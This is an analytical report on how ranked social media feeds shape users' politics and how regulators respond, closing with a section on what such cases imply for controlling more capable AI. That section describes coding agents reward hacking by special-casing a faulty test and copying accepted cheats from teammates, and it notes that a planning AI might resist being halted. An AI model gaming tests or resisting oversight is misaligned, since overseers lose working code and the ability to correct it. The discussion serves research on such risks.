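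Other controls change what the feed contains. Beside its "For You" tab, X has a "Following" tab, which shows only posts from accounts the user follows. X decides what each tab does. In 2023 the Following tab was chronological, but *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) says an algorithm ranks both tabs, with Following prioritizing recent posts. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) still calls Following chronological, so researchers disagree about how the tab orders posts.

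The choice of tab still affects what users see. The 2026 audit found 39% more toxic content, 32% more polarising content and 14% more political content in For You than in Following, so users who want less of these can switch to Following. This comparison does not show whether switching also undoes the effects the ranked feed has already had on them.

### Turning X's ranking on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested this on real users in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, published online in *Nature* in February 2026. In the summer of 2023, without X's involvement, they paid active American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed, either ranked or chronological, for about seven weeks. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

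Before the experiment, 76% of the participants used the ranked feed, X's default, and 24% used the chronological one. Within each group, the researchers could therefore compare those who switched to the other feed with those who stayed. The table gives the differences in percentage points.

| Outcome after seven weeks | Turning ranking on | Turning ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
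| Gave priority to issues that matter to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thought the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Did not have a positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the differences in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the last column are. Neither switch changed which party people identified with or how much more warmly they felt toward their own party than toward the other (affective polarisation).

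The researchers used a browser extension to collect the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the ranked feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. Political activists wrote 27.3% of the posts in the ranked feed and 21.5% in the chronological one, while news organisations wrote 11.3% and 26.7%, respectively. The shift in opinion seems to have come mostly from Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats.

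### Does the difference show a lasting effect?

Turning ranking off did not appear to reverse the effect of turning it on. On an index that combines all the questions about policy and current events, turning ranking on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. If opinions simply followed the current feed, turning it off would have moved people about 0.12 back. The estimate was instead 0.02 in the same conservative direction, with a margin of error of roughly 0.04 either way, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two groups.

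Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the accounts people followed. Participants who switched to the ranked feed began following more conservative activists. By the end, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who then turned ranking off would still see posts from those accounts. This could also explain why attitudes did not change when Meta's users stopped using ranked feeds in the 2020 election experiments.

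The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not prove it. People had chosen their own feeds before it began, and those on the chronological feed were older, better educated and more likely to use X for serious news. The results held when the researchers adjusted for such traits, but the researchers could not adjust for every difference. For example, people who like to control what they read might both choose a chronological feed and react more strongly to a ranked one. The researchers also never turned ranking on for a group and then off again, so they did not observe whether people kept their opinions after returning to the old feed.

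The evidence is stronger for the follows than for the opinions. A user who turns ranking off does not get the feed they would have had if they had never used it. They can unfollow accounts, but they may not remember which ones the algorithm introduced, or may be glad to have found them. If they are glad, it is debatable whether they lost anything.

### Moving hostile posts down the feed

Platforms can also change what ranking favours, which is less blunt than turning it off. Researchers can test this without a platform's permission by using a browser extension that intercepts the feed before it appears on the screen, sends it to their server and shows the user a reordered version.

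Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used this method on X in the summer before the 2024 presidential election. They reported the results in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), which *Science* published in 2025. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility toward the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between parties. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

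The experiment lasted ten days, and 1,256 people completed it. The extension left their feeds unchanged for the first three days. For some participants, it then moved hostile posts far down the feed, which cut the number they saw by 91%. For others, it added hostile posts that agreed with their politics. Afterwards, everyone rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

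People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward their opponents than a comparison group, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change to at least three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. The estimates are imprecise, and the true effect of seeing fewer hostile posts could be from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. While scrolling, those who saw fewer also reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness on a 100-point scale, but this difference was gone by the final survey. About three-quarters of participants did not notice that the extension had affected their experience.

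Gauthier and colleagues found no such effect on feelings when they switched ranking on or off. The two results are compatible, because a chronological feed still contains any hostile posts from the accounts a person follows, whereas Piccardi and colleagues removed nearly all hostile posts from view.

### Five new rankings on three platforms

A week is too short to show whether such an effect would last. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a longer test with 9,386 people from September 2024 to February 2025. They held a competition for new ranking methods, chose three of the entries and added two of their own. Their extension changed people's feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X at the same time.

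Two of the methods moved posts up if software judged them compassionate, curious or well reasoned, and one of the two also moved insults and outrage down. A third replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value. A fourth chose posts that contradicted stereotypes about the parties, and the fifth added news from 95 credible sources.

The gap between people's feelings toward their own party and toward the other shrank by about 1.5 degrees, averaged over all five methods. The researchers estimate that this gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year for four decades, so the drop equals about two and a half years of growth. Trust in other people in general rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Well-being, empathy for opponents and support for political violence did not measurably change. Neither did knowledge of the news, even among people who received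 extra news.

The result is less secure than the size of the study suggests. Stray and colleagues planned to examine ten main outcomes and found significant effects on three, and the effect on polarisation was only just statistically significant. More than 17,000 people had installed the extension, but only 3,739 answered the last survey, though the researchers found no sign that those who dropped out were different. But the study may understate what a platform could achieve, because the extension did not work on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. The effect is also close to what Piccardi and colleagues found with a different method, which makes it easier to believe.

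### What a kinder ranking costs

In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, kinder rankings changed the time people spent on platforms only slightly. People spent 22 seconds less a day on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. Together, the estimates add up to a loss of about 15 seconds a day. The size of the loss matters because a platform might be unable to adopt a kinder ranking alone if it drove users away, as defenders of the structural view suspect. The researchers conclude that one cannot assume every platform has already found the ranking that is best for its business.

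Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on engagement either, but their study was too small to rule out a drop large enough to matter to a platform. People who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the comparison group, and reshared 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. These differences could be due to chance, but if real, they would mean about a sixth fewer likes and over a third fewer reshares.

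Users may also like the new feed less. Participants in the longer study reported slightly worse experiences on average, mostly because of two methods, the one that added news and the one that challenged stereotypes. The method that moved constructive posts up and hostile ones down reduced polarisation by 0.042 standard deviations, more than the average, without a significant decline in people's experiences. It is the most promising of the five, but it needs another test because the best of several methods in one experiment often does less well in the next.

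Neither experiment shows what would happen to a platform that changed alone, and neither measured advertising revenue. Stray and colleagues altered three feeds at once, so a participant who grew bored with the new Facebook feed could not find the old kind on X on the same computer. Participants could still find it on their phones or on other apps, but most evidently did not give up Facebook to do so.

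Giving up engagement ranking would probably reduce people's use of a platform more than moving hostile posts down would. Turning ranking on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, and Meta's users spent much less time on its platforms when they lost it in 2020. Competition may therefore stop a platform from abandoning engagement ranking, but on this evidence it does not stop one from moving hostile posts down, so a platform that doesn't do this is probably choosing not to.

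### Would the problems remain without engagement ranking?

All these experiments assume that ranking is the right thing to change. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) question this in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, using a simulated platform with 500 users. A language model plays each user, based on the age, party, religion and interests of a real respondent to an American election survey. Over 10,000 steps, the users write posts about news stories, repost what they see and decide whom to follow.

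Larooij and Törnberg found three familiar problems: only about 8% of follows crossed party lines, a tenth of users had at least three-quarters of all followers, and more partisan users had slightly more followers than others. They conclude that such problems can arise without recommendation algorithms or engagement ranking.

The basic version of their platform does not quite support this, because it used a simple form of engagement ranking. Half of each feed consisted of posts by strangers, and the program favoured those that other users had reposted. A better test is the version that removed this ranking and showed strangers' posts in chronological order. The most popular user then had 56 followers on average instead of 203, so attention was spread much more evenly. But users still mostly followed their own side, and the link between partisanship and popularity became stronger.

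That last problem was small to begin with. The correlation between partisanship and followers was 0.11, so partisanship accounted for about 1% of the variation in follower counts, and in one of the five runs there was almost no correlation. Larooij and Törnberg also tried favouring empathetic and well-reasoned posts, much as Stray and colleagues did. The share of follows that crossed party lines rose from about 8% to 13%, and partisans lost most of their advantage, but attention became slightly more concentrated.

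The simulation has serious limits, most of which its creators acknowledge. Language models may act out a stereotype of a partisan instead of behaving as a real partisan would. The simulated users do not get bored and leave, so the simulation cannot be used to estimate how many users a platform would lose by changing its feed. Its results also fit poorly with some evidence from X, where real users saw fewer political activists in the chronological feed than in the ranked one.

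Other simulations have done better when researchers checked them against people. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), whose authors include staff at Meta, tested ways to increase engagement with verified news on 13,835 simulated users. Adding news had an effect in the same direction as in a comparable study of humans. In *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026), a chronological feed lowered engagement and spread it more evenly. Gauthier and colleagues also found lower engagement, and Larooij and Törnberg also found a more even spread. Such models may be good enough to show which way a change will push people, but that is far from showing how a whole network would develop without ranking.

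If Larooij and Törnberg are right, changing the ranking formula would not be enough, which supports part of the structural view. But then the success of engagement ranking would not have caused the whole problem. Some of it would come from people's preference for their own side, combined with reposting and following, which social media had before platforms began to rank feeds.

### What European regulators have found

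The European Union has gone furthest in trying to change ranking by law. Its Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In 2026 the Commission announced three preliminary findings that feeds break this law.

The first preliminary finding, on 6 February, concerned TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026). On 10 July the Commission made similar preliminary findings about Instagram and Facebook. It wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, introduce effective breaks and make its recommendations "less engagement-oriented".

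On 6 November the European Commission returned to TikTok. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole" effect, in which the feed recommends more of whatever kind of video a user interacts with. The Commission considers this harmful when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, reports that TikTok had identified some of these problems in its own risk assessments but, according to investigators, had not analysed them properly. Officials told journalists that no EU regulator had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations before. That claim is somewhat overstated, since the Commission had already asked both companies to adapt their recommendations.

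Preliminary findings do not oblige a company to change anything, although the headline of Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) makes them sound like an order. The companies can examine the evidence and reply before the Commission decides. If the Commission confirms a breach, it can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. For Meta, the maximum would be about $11 billion, based on its rate of advertising revenue in mid-2025.

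Both companies reject the findings. A TikTok spokesperson told Gizmodo that the February findings were "categorically false and entirely meritless" (*EU Says TikTok's Addictive Design Likely Violates the Law*). In a statement republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Meta said the July findings overlooked its steps to protect teenagers. Some lawyers have doubts too. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the case against Meta "contestable" and argues that the decision makes more sense as strategy and symbolism.

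A case can also end in an agreement. TikTok settled a separate dispute about advertising transparency in December 2025 by making binding commitments, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding*. But publishing information about advertisements costs a platform much less than changing how it ranks videos. The Commission's demand is also vague, because "less engagement-oriented" does not specify what a feed should maximise instead or how anyone would check. The reranking experiments suggest a more exact demand, such as a limit on how far a feed may promote hostile posts compared with a chronological one.

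### What a court in New Mexico ordered

American courts have reached final judgments faster, but have changed less about ranking. New Mexico sued Meta over children's safety, and the case was heard in two parts (New Mexico Courts, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*, 2026). In February and March 2026, a jury heard claims about unfair business practices. In May, a judge considered whether Meta had created a public nuisance, a legal term for a harm to the community as a whole.

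In March the jury found Meta liable. The claims included enabling child sexual exploitation and making false statements about children's safety online, according to JURIST's *US state court fines Meta for violating New Mexico consumer protection law* (2026), so the verdict was not mainly about ranking. The jury counted 75,000 violations and applied the maximum penalty of $5,000 to each, totaling $375 million, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico*.

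Judge Bryan Biedscheid's ruling of 6 August addressed the design of the feeds more directly. It found Facebook and Instagram to be a public nuisance because Meta had built them to maximise engagement even at the expense of teenagers' health and safety, according to MediaPost's *Judge Fines Meta $567M For Creating 'Nuisance'*. Hendrix (2026), in *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*, describes the $567 million as money for reducing the harm, with $420 million of it for treatment. It is not a fine, despite MediaPost's headline.

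The judge also ordered Meta to change its platforms for young users in New Mexico (Chabba, 2026). Meta must stop people under 18 from spending more than 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined. That averages about three hours a day, so the limit affects only heavy users. Other measures include limits on notifications, tighter control of contact between adults and minors, and safeguards for AI chatbots, according to The Jerusalem Post. The order lasts five years, and Meta said it would appeal.

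The order leaves autoplay, infinite scroll and recommendations unchanged, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*. News From The States reports that the judge repeatedly said he could not order Meta to change them because of the First Amendment, which protects free speech, and Section 230, a provision of a 1996 law that shields companies from liability for what their users publish. But he did not accept that Section 230 protected Meta from liability for the nuisance, according to a briefing by the New Mexico Department of Justice.

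Meta must therefore pay for harm that the judge traced to maximising engagement, but it can continue the practice. The two sums total $942 million, less than two days of Meta's advertising revenue in mid-2025. Similar judgments in many states could add up to a real incentive to change, but a single judgment of this size costs Meta less than a lasting fall in use would. Congress could amend Section 230 to let courts go further, but an ordinary law could not remove the constitutional objection.

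### Keeping children away from feeds

Some governments would rather limit who can use a feed than change how it works. In February 2026 Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, announced a law to bar children under 16 from social media, according to Table.Media's *DSA* (2026). Such a ban avoids the question of what a feed should maximise, and leaves the feed unchanged for everyone above the age limit and for any child who gets past the age check. The Commission already had doubts about such checks, and in April it adopted preliminary findings on Meta's measures to keep out children under 13.

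### How far each kind of steering reaches

At least on X, users can change what they see, but only in their own feeds, and seven weeks without ranking did not measurably change their politics. Re-ranking has a better record, slightly improving how people feel about their political opponents in studies with thousands of volunteers and for up to six months. A platform could make the same change for every user at once.

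Stray and colleagues expect the effect on a whole platform to be larger than in the experiments, because politicians and publishers would have less reason to write hostile posts. But creators could learn to write posts that the software wrongly rates as compassionate or well reasoned, and the new measure would then fail much as earlier ones did. Only a platform can test which happens, and none has published such a test.

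Governments have already changed parts of feeds. Brazil's election law did so on X, and a court in New Mexico has limited teenagers' time on feeds. Neither measure changes what a feed maximises for users in general, and the Commission's cases had not done so by their latest findings in November 2026. If they do, and Meta or TikTok changes its ranking only in Europe, researchers could compare users there with users elsewhere to see whether the regulator had changed the outcome it cared about.

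## Do the two cases tell us anything about more capable AI?

Writers who cite markets and feeds as warnings about AI are arguing by analogy. They reason that trading programs and ranked feeds share certain features with more capable AI, that people lost some control because of those features, and that they will probably lose more as AI becomes more capable. An optimist can use the same cases to argue that people will cope with better AI too, since officials can still halt markets and platforms can still re-rank feeds. Both arguments hold only if more capable AI has the features that mattered in markets and feeds, and no other difference is large enough to change the result.

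### Features that carry over

Competition forced market makers to automate, but pension funds and platforms had more choice. The pressure to adopt general-purpose AI will probably also vary between firms. A freight company whose customers compare ten quotes at once is in much the same position as a market maker, while a hospital is closer to a pension fund.

General-purpose agents are slower than trading programs, but they can still act faster than anyone checks their work. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies methods from other safety-critical industries to the way AI developers supervise their own coding agents. It uses public documents to describe a typical company. The weaknesses it found include a 30-minute delay in monitoring, which may be too long given how quickly agents act. The documents also named nobody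 who could narrow the use of a model, though they named someone who could widen it. The paper notes that companies may have such a person without saying so publicly.

Agents built by different firms will also affect one another, as trading programs do. *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* imagines a disaster in July 2028 that begins with a minor bug at an internet company. Other companies' agents move their work to rival cloud providers, whose agents mistake the traffic for an attack and lock out new customers. Power companies' agents impose blackouts, and small investors' agents chase the swings in share prices. The article attributes the danger to agents "each doing exactly what it's meant to", and compares the disaster to a flash crash that spreads beyond finance. The story is fiction and starts with an ordinary failure. But while exchanges have circuit breakers for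 their own markets, nobody runs one that covers cloud computing, electricity and road traffic together.

The problem of easily measured objectives also applies to more capable AI. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. If they are right, firms will find it easiest to hand over work that a program can score, and they may start judging other work by whatever they can score too, much as platforms did with clicks and comments.

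### Why the differences matter

Trading programs do not anticipate that officials might halt them, and they do not try to prevent it. A more capable system that plans ahead might do both if staying in operation helped it reach its goal. Neither case has tested whether people could control such a system, so the two cases provide almost no evidence about AI that works against its overseers.

Because trading programs are so much easier to control than advanced AI, good news from the two cases is less informative than bad news would be. Suppose the chance of keeping control of automated markets was 95% if people are going to keep control of advanced AI, and 85% if they are going to lose it. Keeping control of markets then improves the odds of keeping control of advanced AI by a factor of only 0.95/0.85, or about 1.1. Losing control of markets would have worsened those odds by a factor of 0.15/0.05,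 or 3. The percentages are invented, but the imbalance holds whenever the earlier case was much easier.

Trading programs and rankers are also built for narrow tasks. A regulator can write price bands for shares because a trading program does little except trade. An agent that can shop, write code, send messages and trade falls under many sets of rules, and the people who enforce one set may not see what it does elsewhere.

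Replacing or pausing these narrow systems has been fairly easy. X replaced its whole ranking model in January 2026, and exchanges can halt trading for 15 minutes with little harm. This is reassuring about more capable AI only if people can still do its work some other way. A company that has dismissed its supply chain staff cannot as easily switch off the agents that replaced them.

Finally, both systems depend on money and attention that people can withdraw. The same check applies to shopping agents, which still spend their users' money. It would weaken in an economy like the one in Critch's story, where automated companies trade mostly with each other.

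The two cases are most useful for judging what happens when firms compete to delegate decisions to systems that do not resist human control. With general-purpose agents, researchers can now look for the same pressures outside trading and feeds.

### Agents that shop and trade

OpenAI launched its Dots assistants in September 2026 and extended them from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 plan on 2 December. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) says a Dot can browse the web, send emails and make purchases, depending on which accounts its user connects. Each Dot has its own cloud computer and keeps working after the user closes the app, according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026). It might watch for flats within a budget, or look for a better deal when an internet bill rises. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people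 in ChatGPT* says Dots will also find ways to help before anyone asks.

For now, users keep a good deal of control. They can see what a Dot is working on, remove tasks and set rules for what it may do alone. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes a separate check before a Dot acts. Before a Dot buys something, the user reviews the items and total and approves the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan.

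OpenAI expects to relax this last safeguard. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* that the company expects users to let their agents handle purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. This need not be a loss of control, since someone who sets a monthly grocery budget still decides how much to spend and delegates only the smaller decisions.

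In April, the Dutch regulator still described human approval of trades as typical. But since May, customers of the broker Robinhood have been able to connect AI agents that trade shares and make credit card purchases without asking for approval each time, according to *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* (Cohen, 2026). By late September, more than 150,000 customers had taken up agentic trading, according to Robinhood (2026), which then announced its own agents that can trade around the clock. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) adds that customers can choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models.

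If many customers pick the same few models, their agents might react to news in the same way and all sell at once, as portfolio insurers did in 1987. There is no evidence yet that this has happened. Price bands would slow the resulting fall in prices during regular hours, but they would not make the agents' strategies more varied.

Other companies block or restrict outside agents. Charles Schwab, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Bank of America restrict agents that try to use customers' accounts, Amazon stops them from buying on its site, and United Airlines has said it will block them from booking tickets. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, told financial advisers in October that the firm might see a particular agent try to log in 30 to 50 times a week. He took the low number as a sign that few clients want to use agents this way, but clients who know that Schwab blocks agents have little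 reason to try.

Schwab allows clients to trade through language models if they use its own login system, but it does not let the models move money. Wurster said this kind of trading was growing. So far, competition has not forced these companies to accept agents unconditionally, though investors evidently think it could hurt them. Schwab's shares fell more than 6% in a single session on fears about Muse, a rival assistant from Meta.

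### Cheating that spreads between agents

Shopping agents mostly act for one user at a time. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied agents that see one another's work. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting the way the work is graded. The 17 experiments covered 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round it took part in.

Each agent had to write a program that passed a set of visible tests, but one test expected a wrong answer. In a simplified example, the program adds numbers and the faulty test expects 2 + 2 to be 5. An honest agent submits correct code, which fails that test, or reports the fault. A cheating agent breaks the instructions by adding a special rule that returns 5 for 2 + 2.

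In many of the experiments, agents could also read a record of their teammates' code, which labeled whether an automatic check had accepted each piece. Vaid varied what the record contained. The results below are for one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. They come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent could see | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| No work by other agents | 7% |
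| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The reviewer did its job almost perfectly, approving only one of 172 cheats. A third of the agents that then saw the cheats still cheated, so rejecting bad work did not stop other agents from learning from it.

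Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code. On the first problem, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%. On a second problem, no agent in the networks cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

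These are clear interaction effects. A model that rarely cheated alone cheated almost every time after it saw a cheat that had been accepted. A company that tested the model by itself would have missed this.

But this is not a clean case of control lost through success. It fails the objective test because the agents broke an explicit instruction and the operator did not get the honest code it had asked for. Individual agents also cheated without any example to copy, as 33% did in the first round in teams with an empty record. Vaid traced much of this cheating to one sentence in the instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When that sentence was included, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents with an empty team record when it was left out.

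There are also ordinary repairs to try. Vaid recommends running hidden tests before labelling any work accepted, and making sure that honest agents' warnings arrive before then. Choosing another model may also help, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. But models do not always rank the same way. In a study by Hu and colleagues that Vaid cites, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

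The simulated traders that learned not to compete are closer to a structural transfer, because they broke no instruction. Vaid's agents are better evidence that current general-purpose models can influence one another, at least in programming tasks with a faulty test. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results do not show how often cheating would start to spread in ordinary use.

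### Many small decisions

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang describe a loss of control that can happen without cheating, through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions" that each save time or money. Companies first let AI write emails and handle administration, then supervise departments and manage supply chains. Managers who insist on making decisions themselves fall behind those who don't. As AI speeds up business, companies need more AI to keep pace, and people lose the skills they would need to take over again, until switching the systems off is like switching off the power grid.

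The three writers call this a structural route, to distinguish it from someone deliberately releasing a dangerous system or from an accident in automated AI research. They forecast it but do not measure how far it has gone. The trading case supports the forecast's claim about competition, but exchanges became better at interrupting trading as automation spread, which is not what one would expect from the forecast.

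### Why people and institutions might set the pace

Kapoor and colleagues also consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the models can do. Two of them, Narayanan and Kapoor, had earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*.

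Their example is medicine, where AI might find new drugs quickly but clinical trials would still take years. Suppose finding a drug takes three years and testing it takes seven. If AI makes the first step ten times faster, the total falls by only about a quarter, from 10 years to 7.3.

Kapoor and colleagues do not want to keep every such bottleneck. They criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed, and would ask whether drug testing could also become faster. They also want society to rely less on aligning AI models and more on resilience, which they call the most neglected defence. Circuit breakers are a good example, because they limit the damage from a crash whatever caused it.

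Agents' weaknesses give the view some support. In a test that Kapoor and colleagues describe, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. But better models could remove that obstacle. The banks' restrictions on agents are more relevant to commerce, because they would slow adoption even if the agents worked perfectly.

Bottlenecks can also support Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's argument. Suppose staff take nine hours to prepare a contract and a manager takes one hour to check it. Skipping the check saves 10% of the time. If AI prepares the contract in six minutes, the check takes up 60 of the 66 minutes, and skipping it saves 91%. The check limits how much time AI saves, as Kapoor and colleagues would expect, but the company now has a much stronger reason to skip it. Whether it does will depend partly on who pays for mistakes and whether the law requires a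 check.

### What would count against each view

Neither side makes specific forecasts for shops or newsrooms, but their arguments imply some. If Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right, shops that accept agents should take customers from those that block them, and banks should gradually stop resisting them. Users would raise their agents' spending limits until few people looked at what the agents bought. In media, people would increasingly get news that agents had chosen and summarised, publishers would write for those agents, and outlets whose editors read every article before publication would fall behind.

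This view would be less convincing if companies that kept requiring human approval held their market share for years after their rivals stopped, or if companies could switch off their agents for a week and do the work themselves without serious losses.

If Kapoor and colleagues are right, adoption should depend on liability, regulation and trust as well as what AI agents can do. Agents might buy groceries long before they arrange mortgages, and newsrooms might automate sports results while editors keep control of disputed stories. Institutions would have time to adapt. It would count against this view if banks, shops and newsrooms all dropped human approval within a year or two of agents becoming good enough, before anyone had reformed the rules.

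Slow adoption would not refute the erosion argument, because the argument includes no timetable and small decisions can add up slowly. A better test is whether people who already use agents can still catch and reverse the agents' mistakes. Counting how often users reject proposed purchases would not be enough, since rejections could fall because agents had improved or because users had stopped checking. To distinguish between these explanations, a company could occasionally have agents propose a plainly wrong purchase, record how many users approve it, and cancel it before any money moves. OpenAI could run this test with volunteers, because its payment system already records each approval.
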